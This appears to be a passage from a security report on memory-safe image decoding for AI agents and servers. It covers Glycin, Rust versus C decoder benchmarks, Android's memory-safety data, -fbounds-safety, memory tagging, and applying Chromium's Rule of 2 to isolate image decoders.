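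On Linux desktops, GNOME's image library Glycin combines Rust with a sandbox. It decodes images in separate processes with limited memory, so a crash doesn't bring down the application. GNOME 49, released in September 2025, made the older image library a thin wrapper around Glycin, so most GNOME applications got the new decoders without code changes. Fedora, Ubuntu and several other distributions have adopted the wrapper.

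Glycin's use of Rust and its sandbox both leave gaps. In June 2025, GNOME listed AVIF, HEIC and JPEG XL as the formats whose loaders its developers hadn't rewritten in Rust. HEIC still depends on libheif, the library that Hacktron exploited. The sandbox works only on Linux, and since September 2025 Glycin has decoded images without it when the system blocks the tool that sets it up. According to the release notes, such a block usually means another sandbox is already in place. Containers often block the same features for other reasons, so an operator who runs Glycin in a container should check that there is another sandbox. Version 4.0, now in beta, still uses sandboxed loaders on Linux.

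### Is safe code slower?

For PNG, the safe decoders are faster than the usual C library. Shnatsel compared six decoders on 2,848 varied images and two processors. The figures are geometric means, which reduce the effect of a few unusual images:

| Decoder | Language | Ryzen 9 7950X, megapixels per second | Apple M4, megapixels per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| image-png, used in Chromium | Rust | 339.9 | 310.5 |
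| zune-png | Rust | 313.2 | 253.7 |
| Wuffs | Wuffs | 290.9 | 246.7 |
| spng | C | 233.1 | 159.1 |
| libpng | C | 180.4 | 177.6 |
| stb_image | C | 174.9 | 163.4 |

The benchmark comes from the image-png project, but it uses an outside collection of pictures. It also agrees with an earlier result. *The Fastest, Safest PNG Decoder in the World* (Tao, 2021) measured Wuffs at 1.22 to 2.75 times the speed of libpng.

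These results don't show that Rust makes decoders fast. Much of Wuffs's speed advantage came from decompressing the whole picture at once instead of row by row, which takes more memory. The developer of Blend2D, a C++ graphics library, announced a PNG decoder faster than other available decoders and argued that the language isn't what matters. Chromium was also harder to beat than ordinary libpng because it had its own tuned version of the decompression code.

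Rust's speed compares less well for JPEG XL. In a reply to Nikkel, Sergey Davidoff timed one lossless picture on a single processor core. The Rust decoder jxl-rs took 20.6 seconds, while the same picture as a lossless WebP took 0.67 seconds. Most of the delay comes from the format, since the C++ library libjxl was also about 20 times slower than WebP, but jxl-rs still took roughly one and a half times as long as libjxl. With several threads, Nikkel found Firefox slightly faster than Safari. Archibald, using a 2024 MacBook Pro, found that medium-quality JPEG XL typically took two to three times as long to decode as AVIF.

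For PNG, the difference in decoding speed would hardly affect an agent's response time. At the average speeds in Shnatsel's Ryzen test, a 12-megapixel picture takes about 29 milliseconds to decode with image-png and 55 with libpng, and the model then takes far longer to answer. Davidoff's picture, which takes 20 seconds to decode, matters more because a harmless file like it would exceed a ten-second limit on a decoding worker.

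### Android's record

Android is the best large-scale test of safe languages, because Google has tracked its flaws for years. Memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 35% in 2022 and 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The yearly number of memory-safety flaws also dropped, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not fall over those years only because other flaws became more common.

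Google did this mainly by writing new code in Rust, without rewriting most of the old code. The figures cover Google's code and the open-source code in Android, so they leave out closed software from phone makers and their suppliers, such as the Samsung decoder that LANDFALL exploited.

Vander Stoep also compares how often the flaws occur. Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust have had one potential memory-safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines, while the historical rate for its C and C++ code is about 1,000 per million. That is a 5,000-fold difference, which Google rounds down to "more than 1000x". The exact ratio is unreliable because it rests on a single flaw. Researchers have also had much longer to search the C and C++ code, though such a large difference is hard to explain by age alone.

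The single flaw was a buffer overflow in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library that decodes AVIF images (CVE-2025-48530). Google found it before the public release. It wouldn't have been exploitable, because Android's memory manager puts an inaccessible page after large blocks of memory, and the overflow would have hit that page and caused a crash.

Rust also seems to have saved Google time. Medium and large Rust changes were rolled back about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review.

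### Hardening the C code that remains

Rewriting a decoder is slow, so Apple developed a C extension, -fbounds-safety, that adds bounds checks to existing code. A programmer can attach a length to a pointer, such as by declaring that a buffer holds `count` items. The compiler then inserts a check before each access, and the program stops if the access would fall outside the buffer. The compiler also rejects code that changes the pointer without updating the length, because an outdated length would make the checks useless.

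Olsson and Stefanski (2025), in *Adopting -fbounds-safety in practice*, estimate that adding the annotations takes about an hour per 2,000 lines. At that rate, a library of 100,000 lines would take about 50 hours. In Apple's 2023 measurements, programs in two benchmark collections ran 5.1% slower on average, ranging from 1% faster to 29% slower, and audio coding slowed by about 1%. The average slowdown is well below the 10% at which developers tend to reject a protection, according to Szekeres and colleagues.

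Apple uses the extension in millions of lines of C, including built-in image parsers and audio codecs. It evidently didn't protect every decoder, since attackers exploited the DNG flaw in 2025. The extension doesn't support C++, so it can't be used for libheif, and programmers can exempt a pointer from the checks. In April 2025, it wasn't in the main version of the Clang compiler, and LLVM, the project that develops Clang, directs people to a preview version.

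Google DeepMind used an AI agent, CodeMender, to add the annotations to parts of libwebp. The agent corrected the resulting compiler errors and had a language model check that the functions still behaved the same way, and human researchers reviewed its changes. Popa and Flynn (2025) write in *Introducing CodeMender* that the annotations would have made the 2023 libwebp flaw unexploitable. That is believable, because the four-byte write in BLASTPASS landed outside the table, and a check would have stopped the decoder before the write. But the annotations protect only copies built with a supporting compiler and the checks switched on, so a copy of libwebp inside a Python package isn't necessarily protected even if the source code is annotated.

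Memory tagging puts the check in the processor. In Arm's design, every 16 bytes of memory have one of 16 tags, and each pointer contains the tag of the block it belongs to. If the tags differ, the processor reports an error and the operating system stops the program. Apple's version, Memory Integrity Enforcement, arrived with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. Its memory manager gives neighbouring blocks different tags, so an overflow into the next block always fails. A write that jumps to a distant block could succeed if the tags happen to match, a chance of roughly one in 16 with random tags.

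Tagging also catches many cases of use-after-free, in which a program keeps using a block of memory after releasing it. *-fbounds-safety* (Na, 2023) treats use-after-free as a separate problem from bounds errors, and Apple's C extension doesn't address it.

| Protection | Reads and writes outside a block | Use-after-free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rust without unsafe code | Stops them while the program runs | The compiler rejects the code |
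| Wuffs | The compiler rejects the code | Can't happen inside the decoder, which never releases memory |
| Bounds annotations | Stops them in annotated code | No protection |
| Memory tagging | Stops most | Stops most |

Tagging works on old C and C++ code without a rewrite, but it needs a processor that supports it. Google's Pixel phones have had that support since the Pixel 8, though Google left tagging off by default. Most servers use x86 processors, which have generally lacked it, so an operator can't count on tagging to protect an inference server.

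### What a safe language leaves open

A Rust program is only as safe as the libraries it calls. CrabbyAVIF reads a file's structure in Rust but can use dav1d, which is written in C and assembly, to decode the compressed picture. Some Rust packages for WebP similarly contained the C library libwebp.

Hardware video decoders cause a similar problem. A program may pass a compressed video to circuits on a graphics card or phone chip through the manufacturer's driver and firmware. Writing the program in Rust doesn't make the driver or firmware safe. In the Pixel 9 demonstration, the researchers escaped the decoder's sandbox through a flaw in a video hardware driver. Google has shipped its first Rust driver for Android's kernel and is working with Arm on one for graphics, but most existing drivers are in C.

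Old formats may never get a memory-safe decoder because few people need them. RodHat's *Android 17 QPR2* (2026) lists a flaw in a decoder for MPEG-2, a video format from the 1990s, among Android's December 2026 fixes. The flaw could let an attacker run code without any action by the user, though Google had no reports of attacks. A service that doesn't need such a format is better off removing the decoder than waiting for a rewrite.

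A new decoder may also reject files that the old one accepted. GNOME's developers knew of problems with some TIFFs and considered keeping the old loader for that format. That would help people with unusual files but leave TIFF with the risks of the old code. Falling back to C only when the Rust decoder fails would be worse, since an attacker could deliberately make a file that causes it to fail.

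Memory-safe languages also don't prevent attacks that need no memory error, such as decompression bombs, injected shell commands and prompt injection. Apache Tika exposed private files even though it runs on Java, and vLLM leaked its memory addresses through Python code.

### Choosing between a safe language and a sandbox

Operators can use Chromium's Rule of 2 to decide where they need a memory-safe language. The rule allows code to combine at most two of three risks: untrusted input, an unsafe language and high privilege. An agent that reads strangers' pictures takes untrusted input, so its decoder needs to be written in a safe language or run with few privileges.

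| Arrangement | Stranger's file | C or C++ | High privilege | Allowed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pillow in the program that holds the agent's keys | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rust PNG decoder in that program | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pillow in a sandboxed worker without keys | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rust program with the keys that calls libheif | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The rule sets a minimum. Chrome's old PNG decoder met it by running in a sandbox, but Google replaced the decoder anyway. Chrome for Developers calls sandboxing "a secondary layer of defense" and prefers to remove the flaws at their source. For an agent, a sandbox has the advantage of covering every format at once. A safe decoder helps most where a sandbox is hard to set up, or where a program with high privileges must read the file itself, for example to get a photo's date from its metadata.

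Using a Python image library doesn't by itself satisfy the rule, because these libraries often decode images in C. Pillow reads the chunks of a PNG in Python but decompresses the pixels in C. It relies on C libraries for JPEG, WebP, TIFF and JPEG 2000, and the usual add-on for HEIC contains libheif. OpenCV calls many of the same C libraries. An inference server that has broad cloud permissions and uses either Pillow or OpenCV in its main process therefore has all three risk factors.

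An operator can fix this by moving Pillow into a worker that handles a single file, which keeps the existing code and formats. A service that accepts only PNG and JPEG could instead have the worker run a small Rust program that returns raw pixels. Decoders can round JPEG colours slightly differently, so the operator should test the model on the new output before switching.
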